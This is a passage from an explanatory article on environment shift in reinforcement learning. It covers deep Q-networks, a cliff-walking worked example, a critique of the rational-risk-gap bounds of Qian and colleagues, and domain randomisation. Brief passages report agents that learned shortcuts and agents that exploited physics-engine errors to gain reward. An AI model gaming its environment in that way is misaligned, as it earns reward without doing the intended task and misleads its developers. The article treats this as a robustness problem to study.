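# Domain randomisation and regularisation as defences against environment shift in reinforcement learning

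## When deployment differs from training: deep Q-networks and environment shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Developers usually train the agent in a simulator or another controlled setting, which seldom matches the one where it is later used. This difference is called an *environment shift*, and even a small one can cause an agent that scored well in training to fail. Two defences that take little effort to apply are domain randomisation, which varies the training environment, and regularisation, which constrains the agent's neural network.

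### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each step, the environment is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the environment returns a numerical reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The *transition kernel* $p(s' \mid s,a)$, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

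Anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and linkages. Wear in a gearbox therefore changes the environment, even though the gearbox is inside the robot.

A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one play of a game, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards collected along the way. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The *action-value function* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values one step later:

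$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

For the best possible policy, the average over next actions gives way to a maximum:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

An agent that had $Q^{*}$ would not need to plan, because it could take the action with the highest value in its current state. But $Q^{*}$ depends on the kernel $p$, so it is specific to one environment, and a change to $p$ in a single state can alter the values of every state that leads there.

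### The deep Q-network

Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, estimates $Q^{*}$ without requiring $p$. The original version keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. A table is impractical when the state is a screen full of pixels, so in 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues replaced it with a neural network, the *deep Q-network* (DQN).

1. The network takes in a state and puts out one number for each action, $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.
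2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number. With a small probability it takes a random action instead, so that it goes on trying alternatives.
3. It stores each transition, the tuple $(s,a,r,s')$, in a memory known as the *replay buffer*.
4. The training algorithm samples a batch of stored transitions at random and computes a target for each: $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^{-})$. The weights $\theta^{-}$ belong to the *target network*, a copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes every so many steps and freezes in between.
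5. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the loss, the squared difference $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$.

Neighbouring transitions tend to be similar, so sampling randomly from the buffer makes the training data more varied. Freezing the target keeps it from changing with every update. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), both techniques improve performance dramatically. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the agent takes the highest-valued action, called the *greedy* choice.

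These steps replace the sum over $p$ in the Bellman equation with sampled next states, so they never use the transition kernel directly. The network therefore learns about the dynamics only from transitions in the training environment, which makes it vulnerable to environment shift in two ways.

A deep Q-network (DQN) has no training data to support its value estimates in states it never encountered. Sutton and Barto note in their section on *Q-learning* that the tabular version converges to $Q^{*}$ only if every state-action pair continues to receive updates. A DQN's loss has no term for a state absent from the replay buffer. The network still outputs values for that state, but they depend on how weights fitted to other states happen to generalise. Greedy action selection makes the problem worse because it picks the action with the highest estimate, so one badly overestimated action is enough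 to make the agent choose wrongly.

If the dynamics have changed, values that were exactly right for the training kernel may be wrong, even in familiar states. A DQN has no separate model of the dynamics to correct, and with its weights fixed it cannot learn from its mistakes.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested DQN and several other deep agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games they had trained on. Scores dropped even though the variations were small changes meant to make the games simpler. The paper attributes the drop to shortcuts the agents had learned, meaning cues that accompany success in the original game but stop doing so once the game changes.

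### What can shift, and how far

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by which part of the interaction changes. Driving illustrates most of these shifts, and Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use it for the same purpose in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A new town changes the *starting state*. Fog or dusk changes the *observation*, because the sensors register the same scene differently. A wet road changes the *dynamics*, because the same turn of the wheel now moves the car differently. A new destination changes the *reward*. Wibowo and colleagues add a fifth source, the implementation of the policy. For example, rounding a network's weights to run it on cheaper hardware can alter its actions even though the environment has not changed.

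Whether a shift changes the dynamics or only the starting state depends partly on what counts as the state. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a world in which the agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the bridge is moved by one cell in the test version. If the state is only the agent's position, the dynamics have changed, because a step that was safe in training now ends in lava. But if the state also includes the map, only the starting state has changed.

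As a policy improves, it visits different states, so the data in the buffer change. Wibowo and colleagues count this as a by-product of learning rather than an environment shift, since the rules that generate the data stay the same. By the same reasoning, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule involve no shift, even though the scene keeps changing, but changing the rule so that they jump two cells is a shift.

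Researchers have studied some of these shifts more than others. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) catalogued 52 test environments in *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier version of their survey. Of these, 39 varied the state and 27 varied the observations, but only 19 varied the dynamics, and just one varied the dynamics alone. This is because repainting a simulated scene takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Evidence that a method copes with new scenery is therefore much easier to find than evidence that it copes with new dynamics, and a method that does well on new scenery may still fail on new dynamics.

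Deployment conditions may fall within the training distribution or outside it. In Procgen, a suite of arcade games with computer-generated levels, researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range that the generator can produce. Most test levels are new to the agent, but they come from the same generator as the training levels. A robot that moves from its simulator to a real workshop may face conditions that no simulator setting matches. For example, suppose an agent trains in environments that ignore its chosen action between 0% and 20% of the time. A test at 13% is a new sample from the training distribution, but a test at 50% lies outside it, so good results at 13% are weak evidence that the agent will do well at 50%.

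*Zero-shot transfer* means deploying the trained policy in the new environment with no further learning. Kirk and colleagues give two reasons for studying this case. First, deep reinforcement learning often needs too much data and makes too many dangerous mistakes to learn during deployment. Second, where a failure would be serious, someone will have to verify or audit the policy, which is expensive, and do so again after each update. The definition still allows a policy with memory to adjust its behaviour within an episode based on the results of its earlier actions. A plain DQN cannot do this because it responds only to its current input.

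### A worked example: the cliff

Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a standard test environment adapted from Sutton and Barto's textbook, is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the bottom-right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. A step into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. The shortest safe route goes up one cell, along the cliff edge and down again, which takes 13 moves, while a route one row higher takes 15.

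With no randomness in the environment, the edge path is best and scores −13. Suppose instead that the environment replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one 10% of the time, a rate called the *slip probability*. There are four actions, so each step has a 2.5% chance of an accidental move in any given direction. On the edge path, the agent can fall at 11 steps. It falls if it slips to the right on the first step or downwards on any of the ten steps along the brink. The chance of at least one fall in a crossing is about $1 - 0.975^{11}$, or 24%. A fallen agent has to start over and may fall again, so it averages roughly 0.32 falls per episode, which lowers its score by 32 points. On the path one row higher, the chance of falling is about 3%. Most of that risk comes from the first step, which no route avoids, because a fall later on takes two bad slips close together.

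The harm from an environment shift depends on its direction as well as its size. An agent trained without slips learns the edge path, and when deployed with slips it scores on average more than 25 points worse than it would have by taking the detour. An agent trained with slips learns the detour, and when deployed without slips it loses 2 points because it takes two unnecessary steps. Any symmetric measure of the distance between the two environments' transition kernels is the same in both cases, but the first loss is more than ten times the second.

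The source of the randomness matters too. In Sutton and Barto's original version the environment never slips, but the agent itself takes a random action 10% of the time in order to explore. The walks across the grid look just like those of an agent with a 10% slip probability. Yet Q-learning still learns the edge path, and during training it now and then falls off. The difference is in the bookkeeping. When the agent explores, the algorithm records the random action under its own name, and the maximum in the target assumes that only the best actions will follow, so the danger of exploring never enters the values. When the environment slips, the algorithm records the action the agent *chose* along with the bad state that came of it, and the value of walking on the brink goes down. Random exploration in training is therefore no substitute for randomness in the dynamics. (Sarsa, a related algorithm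 whose target uses the action the agent really takes next, does learn the detour from exploration alone.)

Even with slips in training, an agent that maximises its average return will not always take the detour. When the slip probability is below about 0.8%, the edge path has the higher average return, because the detour's two extra steps reduce the return by more than the falls they prevent would. Near 0.8%, an agent on the edge path still falls about once in 45 crossings. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) found that in a modified cliff world with random slips, REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that maximises average return, produced a policy more likely to fall than one from a risk-averse method.

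Training without noise can sometimes be the better choice, even when deployment is noisy. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024), by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, Harvard and Yale, added controlled amounts of noise to the transition kernels of various environments. Some agents trained without noise did better in the noisy environments than agents trained in them. This is consistent with the cliff calculation, which assumes that each policy has been learned perfectly in its training environment. Real agents learn imperfectly, and noise can make learning harder. Where a slip is not as costly as falling off a cliff, a policy learned well without noise may therefore do better than one learned badly under the deployment conditions.

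A description of the task also needs to specify how the agent slips. In Gymnasium's slippery version, described in EnvPool's *toy text* documentation, the agent moves in the intended direction or either of the two perpendicular directions with equal probability. An agent walking along the cliff edge therefore has a one-in-three chance of falling at each step, compared with one in forty under the 10% rule.

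### Two families of defence

In domain randomisation, developers train the agent in many versions of the environment, drawing parameters such as the slip probability at random from a chosen range, and hope that deployment will resemble a version the agent has already seen. Regularisation constrains the network instead, which is meant to give more reasonable values in unfamiliar states. L2 regularisation adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations, for each input, to zero mean and unit variance, and weight normalisation writes each weight vector as a direction multiplied by a separately learned length. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) tests both kinds of defence on DQNs using the *rational risk gap*, the absolute difference between the value a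 policy loses through suboptimal actions in deployment and the same loss in training. Its agents train with slips and deploy without them, which is the milder shift on the cliff grid. The harsher shift is to train without slips and deploy with them. Randomising the slip probability in training would prepare the agent for this shift by putting falls into the replay buffer, though the agent would waste two steps if deployment had no slips. Regularisation adds no falls to the buffer, so a network trained only on a slip-free grid is still likely to favour the path along the edge.

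## Splitting the gap between training and deployment into shift and learning error

An agent can lose reward in deployment because the environment has changed or because the agent never learned the training environment well. Qian and colleagues bound these two losses separately, and conclude from the bounds that domain randomisation and regularisation should both help. The split is useful, but the bounds give weaker support for either defence than the paper suggests.

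### Rational value loss and the rational risk gap

The theory covers episodes of a fixed length $H$, the *horizon*, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and no discounting. Less reward remains near the end of an episode, so the optimal value of an action depends on the step $h$ as well as the state. $Q_h^{*}$ denotes the optimal values in training and $Q_h^{*,\dagger}$ those in deployment. A dagger marks deployment in the other symbols too. An action is *perfectly rational* if no other action has a higher value in deployment. When a policy $\pi$ takes the action $a_h^{\pi}$ in state $s$, its *rational value loss* is the amount by which that action falls short of the best one:

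$$\ell_h^{\dagger}(s)=\max_{a}Q_h^{*,\dagger}(s,a)-Q_h^{*,\dagger}(s,a_h^{\pi})$$

On the cliff grid without slips, an agent that takes the detour loses its 2 points in a single decision, in the cell above the start. From there, reaching the goal takes 12 moves if the agent goes right and 14 if it goes up. Each of its other moves is optimal from the cell it is in.

The *expected rational value risk* $\mathcal R(\pi)$ is the sum of the average losses over a deployment episode, in the states that the learned policy itself visits. Each loss is the amount by which an action lowers the best total reward still achievable. The losses therefore add up to the difference between the best possible return and the policy's return, which is 2 points for the detour. With rewards between 0 and 1, this risk cannot exceed $H$.

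The *empirical rational value risk* $\hat{\mathcal R}(\pi)$ is the training counterpart, an average over the states $s_h^t$ that the agent met in $T$ training episodes:

$$\hat{\mathcal R}(\pi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ell_h(s_h^t)$$

Here $\ell_h$ is the same loss computed with the training values $Q_h^{*}$. The states come from all the policies the agent had during training, including early ones that visited cells the final policy would never enter. The formula evaluates the final policy's actions in those cells too, so the losses no longer add up to a shortfall in return. An action at step $h$ can lose all the remaining reward, up to $H-h+1$. With a horizon of 50, the empirical risk can therefore reach $50+49+\dots+1 = 1{,}275$, while the expected risk is at most 50.

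The rational risk gap is therefore $|\mathcal R(\pi)-\hat{\mathcal R}(\pi)|$, which can overstate or understate what a policy loses in deployment. A policy that acts optimally along its own route but would act badly in cells it no longer visits has a positive gap, even though it loses nothing in deployment. The gap is zero for any policy that loses the same amount in training and deployment, however large that amount is.

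Qian and colleagues show that the gap is at most twice the sum of two parts:

$$\text{extrinsic gap}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\left|\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D_h^{\dagger}}\,Q_h^{*,\dagger}(s,a_h^{\pi})-\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D_h}\,Q_h^{*}(s,a_h^{\pi})\right|$$

$$\text{intrinsic gap}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\left|\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D_h}\,Q_h^{*}(s,a_h^{\pi})-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}Q_h^{*}(s_h^t,a_h^{\pi})\right|$$

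$\mathcal D_h$ and $\mathcal D_h^{\dagger}$ are the distributions of states that the learned policy visits at step $h$ in training and in deployment. $\Pi$ is the set of policies the agent could have learned, and "sup" means the largest value over that set. The extrinsic gap is the difference between the true averages in the two environments, while the intrinsic gap is the difference between the true average in the training environment and the average over the data. The factor of two arises because a loss involves two actions, the rational one and the one taken.

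Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) had already split the gap in returns this way in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*. They likened the intrinsic error to overfitting in supervised learning. They called the part due to shift the external error and likened it to transferring a model to a new task.

### Wasserstein distance and Rademacher complexity

To bound the extrinsic gap, Qian and colleagues measure how far apart two environments are with the *1-Wasserstein distance* $W_1$. If two probability distributions are pictured as two heaps of sand, $W_1$ is the least work, in mass times distance, needed to reshape one heap into the other.

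Suppose an agent in an open part of a grid chooses to move right. Without slips, it always lands in the right-hand cell. With a slip probability of 10%, it lands there 92.5% of the time and in each of the other three neighbouring cells 2.5% of the time. Each of those three cells is two moves from the right-hand cell, so the distance between the two distributions is $3\times0.025\times2=0.15$ cells.

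For a pair of transition kernels, $W_1(p^{\dagger},p)$ is the largest such distance over all states and actions. On the cliff grid, the largest value occurs at the far end of the cliff edge. An agent that tries to step off there returns to the start if the move succeeds, but a slip in one of the other three directions leaves it 10 or 12 moves away. The distance for that action is $0.025\times(10+12+12)=0.85$ cells.

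The intrinsic gap calls for a measure of how easily a set of functions can fit accidents in the data. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well the set can fit pure noise. Take $n$ data points and toss a coin for each to give it a sign $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Then choose the function whose values line up best with the signs, and average over all possible tosses:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\,\frac{\sigma_1 f(s_1)+\dots+\sigma_n f(s_n)}{n}$$

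With two data points and functions that take only the values $+1$ and $-1$, a set containing a single function has complexity 0, because on average the function agrees with the random signs as often as it disagrees. The set of the two constant functions has complexity ½, because it can match both signs only when they are the same, which happens half the time. The set of all four possible functions has complexity 1, because it can always match both signs.

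### The three theorems

Theorem 1 bounds the extrinsic gap by

$$L_s H\, W_1(p_0^{\dagger},p_0)+H^2L_s(L_p+1)\,W_1(p^{\dagger},p),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $p$ is the transition kernel. The constant $L_s$ limits how steeply values change across the state space: two states at distance $d$ differ in value by at most $L_s d$, for every policy in $\Pi$. The constant $L_p$ limits how far a change in the kernel moves the distribution of states the agent visits.

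Theorem 2 bounds the intrinsic gap. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is no more than $B_1+B_2+B_3$, where

$$B_1=L_{\Pi}H\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal A|},\qquad B_2=2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat{\mathfrak R}_h(\mathcal Q_{\Pi}),\qquad B_3=3H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4H/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

$|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $L_{\Pi}$ limits how much average values change with the policy. $\mathcal Q_{\Pi}$ is a set of value functions, one for each policy and step. Qian and colleagues measure the complexity of this set on the training states.

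Theorem 3 adds the two bounds and doubles them, so the rational risk gap is at most

$$2L_sH\,W_1(p_0^{\dagger},p_0)+2H^2L_s(L_p+1)\,W_1(p^{\dagger},p)+2B_1+2B_2+2B_3.$$

From left to right, these are the starting-state, dynamics, policy-drift, complexity and sampling terms. This assumes the reward for an action is the same in both environments. If it can differ by up to $\varphi$ per step, a corollary adds $H(H+1)\varphi$.

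**Proof of Theorem 1.** Both the states and their values differ between training and deployment, and the proof changes one at a time. With the values held fixed, the two distributions of visited states start $W_1(p_0^{\dagger},p_0)$ apart, and by assumption each step adds at most $L_pW_1(p^{\dagger},p)$. The difference in average value is at most $L_s$ times the distance between the distributions.

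With the states held fixed, the proof compares values by backward induction. At step $H$ the value of an action is its immediate reward, which is the same in both environments. At step $H-1$ the values can differ only because the action leads to different next states, which accounts for at most $L_sW_1(p^{\dagger},p)$. Each earlier step adds the same amount to this bound, so at step $h$ the difference is at most $(H-h)L_sW_1(p^{\dagger},p)$. Summing over all steps gives the dynamics term a factor of $H(H-1)/2$, which the paper rounds up to $H^2$.

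**Proof of Theorem 2.** The training states come from successive policies, while the gap concerns the states the final policy visits. Qian and colleagues call this mismatch *policy drift*. They measure it by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that must move between actions to turn one policy into another. They assume that the initial policy picks actions uniformly at random and that each episode changes the policy only slightly, then add up the permitted changes.

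The rest of the error comes from having finitely many episodes, and the proof bounds it by *symmetrisation*. It introduces an imaginary second set of episodes, drawn from the same policies, and replaces the true average with the average over this set. The two sets are interchangeable, so swapping an episode with its counterpart makes no difference on average. Each swap flips the sign of the difference between the two, which introduces the random signs used in Rademacher complexity. Replacing one episode changes an average by at most $H/T$, and a standard inequality turns this bound into the sampling term.

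The symmetrisation step requires states from different episodes to be independent. This holds at best approximately for a learning agent, because its policy in each episode depends on earlier episodes.

### The bound in numbers

Take a horizon of 50 and, for illustration, set $L_s$ and $L_p$ to 1. A 10% slip probability in open cells then gives a dynamics term of

$$2\times50^2\times1\times(1+1)\times0.15=1{,}500.$$

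The gap can never exceed 1,275, so a bound of 1,500 adds no information. Using the exact factor $H(H-1)/2$ instead of rounding it up to $H^2$ lowers the term to 735, which is a useful limit. But Theorem 1 uses the largest distance anywhere on the grid, which is the cliff's 0.85 rather than 0.15. This raises the term to 8,500, or 4,165 with the exact factor, and both values exceed 1,275.

Setting $L_s$ to 1 is not pessimistic. Dividing the cliff grid's rewards by 100 brings them to roughly the scale the theory assumes. At that scale, stepping off the far end of the brink has a value of −1.13, and stepping down from the next cell, onto the goal, has a value of −0.01. The two cells are one move apart, so $L_s$ is at least 1.12 if some policy in $\Pi$ steps down from both.

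The learning terms are large as well. The table uses the 5,000 training episodes of Qian and colleagues' experiments, four actions, $L_{\Pi}=1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| Term | Value | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 (same start) | Training starts closer to those in deployment |
| Dynamics | 1,500 | Training dynamics closer to those in deployment |
| Policy drift | 167 | A sharper proof |
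| Complexity | at most 219 | Fewer possible policies, or more episodes |
| Sampling | 432 | More episodes |

The complexity figure is an upper bound for the cliff grid, where the agent chooses an action in 37 cells. It assumes that $\Pi$ contains every possible policy. A policy can then best fit the random signs by taking either the highest-valued or the lowest-valued action in each cell, which gives $\hat{\mathfrak R}_h\le\tfrac12(H-h+1)\sqrt{37/T}$. In this example, even a regulariser that left a single policy in $\Pi$ could reduce the complexity term by no more than 219 points.

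The bound's dependence on the horizon is more informative than its size. The dynamics term grows with the square of the horizon, while the starting-state term grows only linearly, because altered dynamics act at every step and an altered start acts once. Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulation with 128-step episodes, where they added a random vector of size 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 either to the starting state or to every transition. The gap stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 when they shifted the starting state, but rose from 11 to 73,300 when they shifted the transitions.

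In Wang and colleagues' theorem, the effect of a shift in dynamics can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Qian and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each step adds at most a fixed amount to the distance between the state distributions. That assumption may not hold in the cliff grid. Suppose one agent is above the last cliff cell and another is next to it, above the goal. They are one move apart, but if both step down, the first returns to the start and the second reaches the goal, which leaves them 11 cells apart.

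### Which terms each defence can change

Qian and colleagues argue that L2 regularisation, layer normalisation and weight normalisation limit the complexity of the value functions and therefore shrink the complexity term. The difficulty lies in how they define those functions:

$$\mathcal Q_{\Pi}=\{\,s\mapsto Q_h^{*}(s,a_h^{\pi}) : \pi\in\Pi,\ h\in\{1,\dots,H\}\,\}$$

Each function gives the *true* optimal value of the action that a policy $\pi$ would take. The environment fixes $Q_h^{*}$, and the definition does not use the network's own estimates $Q(s,a;\theta)$. A regulariser can therefore lower the complexity term only by removing policies from $\Pi$.

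Capping the size of the weights in a DQN with the common ReLU activation does not reduce the set of greedy policies it can represent. Halving every weight and bias in the last layer halves all the outputs, so the action with the highest output stays the same. ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the earlier layers can be rescaled in a similar way. The network can therefore make the same greedy choices with arbitrarily small weights.

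The case for weight normalisation is even weaker. Any nonzero weight vector can be written as a direction times a length, so the method changes the path training takes but not the functions the network can represent. Layer normalisation changes those functions, but the paper contains no proof that it rules out any greedy policy. All three methods may lead training to a better policy within the same set, but Theorem 2 cannot reflect this benefit because it takes the worst case over the whole set.

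Other theories do connect the bound to the policy's parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that if the parameters have a bounded norm, the complexity is at most of order $\beta\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of episodes, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the return responds to the parameters. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a similar result for parameters with norm up to any constant $K$.

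Both results require actions to vary smoothly with the weights, but greedy choices can change abruptly after a tiny change in one weight. Wang and colleagues tested policies that choose by *softmax*, which makes higher-scoring actions more likely and uses a temperature to set how evenly the probability is spread. Raising the temperature from 0.001 to 1,000 made the policy smoother and reduced the gap from 0.554 to 0.471. Qian and colleagues' DQNs also use softmax, but at a temperature of $10^{-7}$, which is almost always greedy in practice.

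One corollary in Qian and colleagues uses the network's learned values in place of the true training values when the true ones are unknown. This adds $2H\varepsilon$ to the bound, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the learned values in any state. A regulariser would lower this term if it made the estimates more accurate everywhere, but raise it if it pulled them too far towards zero.

Regularisation can do even less about the dynamics term, which contains no weights, activations or other property of the trained network. It could act only indirectly, by shrinking $\Pi$, which might lower $L_s$ because $L_s$ has to hold for every policy in $\Pi$. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, the shift term does include the smoothness of the policy, so regularisation could directly limit the damage from a shift by making the policy respond less sharply to small changes in state. But the theorem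 also requires smooth transitions, and Wang and colleagues note that it does not apply to environments with discrete states, such as grids.

Domain randomisation can either reduce or increase the dynamics term. Suppose a simulator redraws the slip probability at every step, uniformly between 0% and 20%. The training kernel is then the same as with a fixed slip probability of 10%. In open cells, the Wasserstein distance between the kernels for two slip probabilities is 1.5 times the difference between those probabilities. If the agent slips 13% of the time in deployment, randomisation reduces the distance from 0.195 to 0.045, compared with training without slips. If the agent never slips in deployment, randomisation increases the distance from 0 to 0.15.

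In this example the bound depends only on the average of the range, so adding variety without changing the average does not improve it. The usual argument for randomisation, however, is that a policy has to work in many versions of the environment at once. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, deployment has no slips, so randomising the slip probability lowers the dynamics term only if it lowers the average slip probability in training.

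### Policy drift in a near-greedy agent

The policy-drift term is also looser than it needs to be. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the definition of $L_{\Pi}$ alone limits the drift to $L_{\Pi}$ at each step. The proof of Theorem 2 also assumes that the policy changes slowly, yet it gives a weaker limit of $L_{\Pi}\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal A|}$, which is $1.18L_{\Pi}$ with two actions, $1.67L_{\Pi}$ with four and larger still with more.

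DQN also seems to violate that assumption. Qian and colleagues get their result by limiting the change per episode to $\alpha=4\log|\mathcal A|/T^2$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. With four actions and 5,000 episodes, at most about 0.03% of the probability in any state can move from one action to another in an episode. When a near-greedy agent changes its preferred action, almost 100% moves at once. The limit applies to every state, so one such change in a single state breaks it.

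*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single gradient update changes the greedy action of a DQN variant on 15 Atari games. On average, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states. In Pong, each update still changed it in about 5% of states late in training, when the score had stopped improving. More than 50 practitioners surveyed for the paper guessed how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and their median guess was 1,000.

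The likely cause is that all states share the same weights. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how updating on one batch of transitions also changes the network's outputs for states outside the batch. Atari games are far larger than the grids Qian and colleagues used, but Schaul and colleagues also examined Catch, a toy game small enough to solve exactly. There too, churn was most closely associated with using a network or another function approximator instead of a table.

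The violation barely affects the theorem, because the trivial limit on drift holds without any assumption about how fast the policy changes. Using this limit would remove the doubtful assumption and reduce the policy-drift term in the table from 167 to 100.

### Where the split remains useful

These problems do not affect the distinction between shift and learning error, which has practical consequences. With unlimited training episodes, the sampling term goes to zero but the dynamics term does not change, so more training in the wrong environment does not reduce shift. The distinction may also explain why some agents in *The Indoor-Training Effect* did better after training without noise, because a decrease in learning error can outweigh an increase in shift.

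The split also suggests a control for any test of a defence, which is to train and deploy the agent in the same environment. With no shift, the whole gap is learning error. If regularisation shrinks the gap as much there as it does under shift, it is improving learning rather than protecting against the change in environment. On small grids, researchers can compare the gaps directly instead of relying on the bounds, because backward induction gives exact values. In larger problems they have to estimate the risk, which introduces errors that need their own breakdown. For language models, *In LLM reasoning, there is irrationality on top of value misalignment* (2026) attributes these errors to finite candidate answers, finite prompts and imperfect verifiers.

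## How domain randomisation works

In domain randomisation, each version of the training environment has its own parameters $\xi$, such as friction or slip probability, and therefore its own transition kernel $p_\xi$. Developers choose a probability distribution $\rho$ over the parameters, often a uniform one, and train for the highest average return:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\rho}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

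Here $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the expected return of the policy with network weights $\theta$ in the environment with parameters $\xi$. For a DQN, the training loop is as follows.

1. Draw $\xi$ from $\rho$ and set up the simulator with those parameters.
2. Run an episode, with the usual occasional random action.
3. Store its transitions in the replay buffer, normally without recording $\xi$.
4. Update the network on random batches from the buffer, which mix transitions from many parameter settings.
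5. Go back to step 1 until training ends.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reports that drawing simulator parameters once per episode is the most common choice, though it has no rigorous justification. Redrawing them at every step makes training noisier and can make the simulation physically unrealistic. If a simulator resizes the cubes in a stack but leaves them where they are, they lose contact or overlap. Moving them back into place at every step would create motion that no real stack shows. Domain randomisation keeps drawing new environments during training, whereas its predecessors in robust control and robot learning fixed their set of environments at the start, according to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026).

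### Randomising appearance and dynamics

Visual randomisation varies colours, textures, lighting or camera position. Dynamics randomisation varies masses, friction, motor strength or delays, and so changes the transition kernel. An agent trained with visual randomisation alone has experienced only one set of dynamics.

Domain randomisation predates deep learning. In 1995 Nick Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and motors during training, and achieved what Muratore and colleagues call arguably the first transfer from simulation to reality in robotics. The modern version began with randomising the simulation's appearance, which Josh Tobin and colleagues did for robot arms in 2017. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues note in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) that such early work did not randomise the dynamics. Xue Bin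 Peng and colleagues did so in 2018, varying properties such as the masses and damping of a robot arm's links. Their policy, which had a memory, learned to push an object in simulation and then did so with a real arm. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to AI agents that call software tools, replacing noisy sensors and worn motors with garbled text and temporary server errors.

### Why variety might help

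One explanation is that domain randomisation works through coverage. Dai and colleagues describe the common practice as including so many variations in training that the real world would ideally be one of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that randomisation can help if the real system lies within or near the training variations, but offers no guarantee for arbitrary conditions. Under some training conditions, Dai and colleagues' agents coped with randomised visuals but failed with the simulator's default visuals, even though these were simpler.

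Randomisation may also stop the agent from exploiting the quirks of a particular simulator. Muratore and colleagues cite agents that learned to exploit errors in a physics engine. A trick that works only at one friction value earns little reward when friction changes every episode. They also describe a measure of this kind of overfitting, the *simulation optimisation bias*, which is how much better a policy performs in its training environments than in others from the same distribution. On average, this bias shrinks as the number of training environments grows. But randomisation only protects against quirks that vary between episodes. If the engine handles contact between objects wrongly at every friction value, the agent can exploit that error in every episode.

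A policy with memory can also work out the parameters during the episode and adapt. If a box hardly moves when pushed, it is probably heavy, and the policy should push harder next time. Recurrent networks can do this because they carry information forward from earlier steps. Dai and colleagues found that agents trained with visual randomisation relied more heavily on their recurrent layers than those trained without it. A plain DQN, which has no memory, can benefit only from coverage and the loss of exploitable quirks.

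### What a DQN without memory learns

Suppose a DQN is flexible enough to fit any table of values. Because its loss is a squared error, the best output for a state-action pair is the mean of the targets for that pair in the buffer. The transitions behind those targets come from different parameter settings. The share that comes from setting $\xi$ is

$$w(\xi\mid s,a)=\frac{\rho(\xi)\,d_{\xi}(s,a)}{\sum_{\xi'}\rho(\xi')\,d_{\xi'}(s,a)},$$

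where $d_{\xi}(s,a)$ is the average number of times per episode that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ under $\xi$. The mean target is therefore

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{\xi}w(\xi\mid s,a)\sum_{s'}p_{\xi}(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The network does not receive $\xi$ as an input, so the maximum depends only on $s'$. This makes it possible to add up the kernels first. At a fixed point, where the network's outputs equal their mean targets, the values $\bar Q$ satisfy

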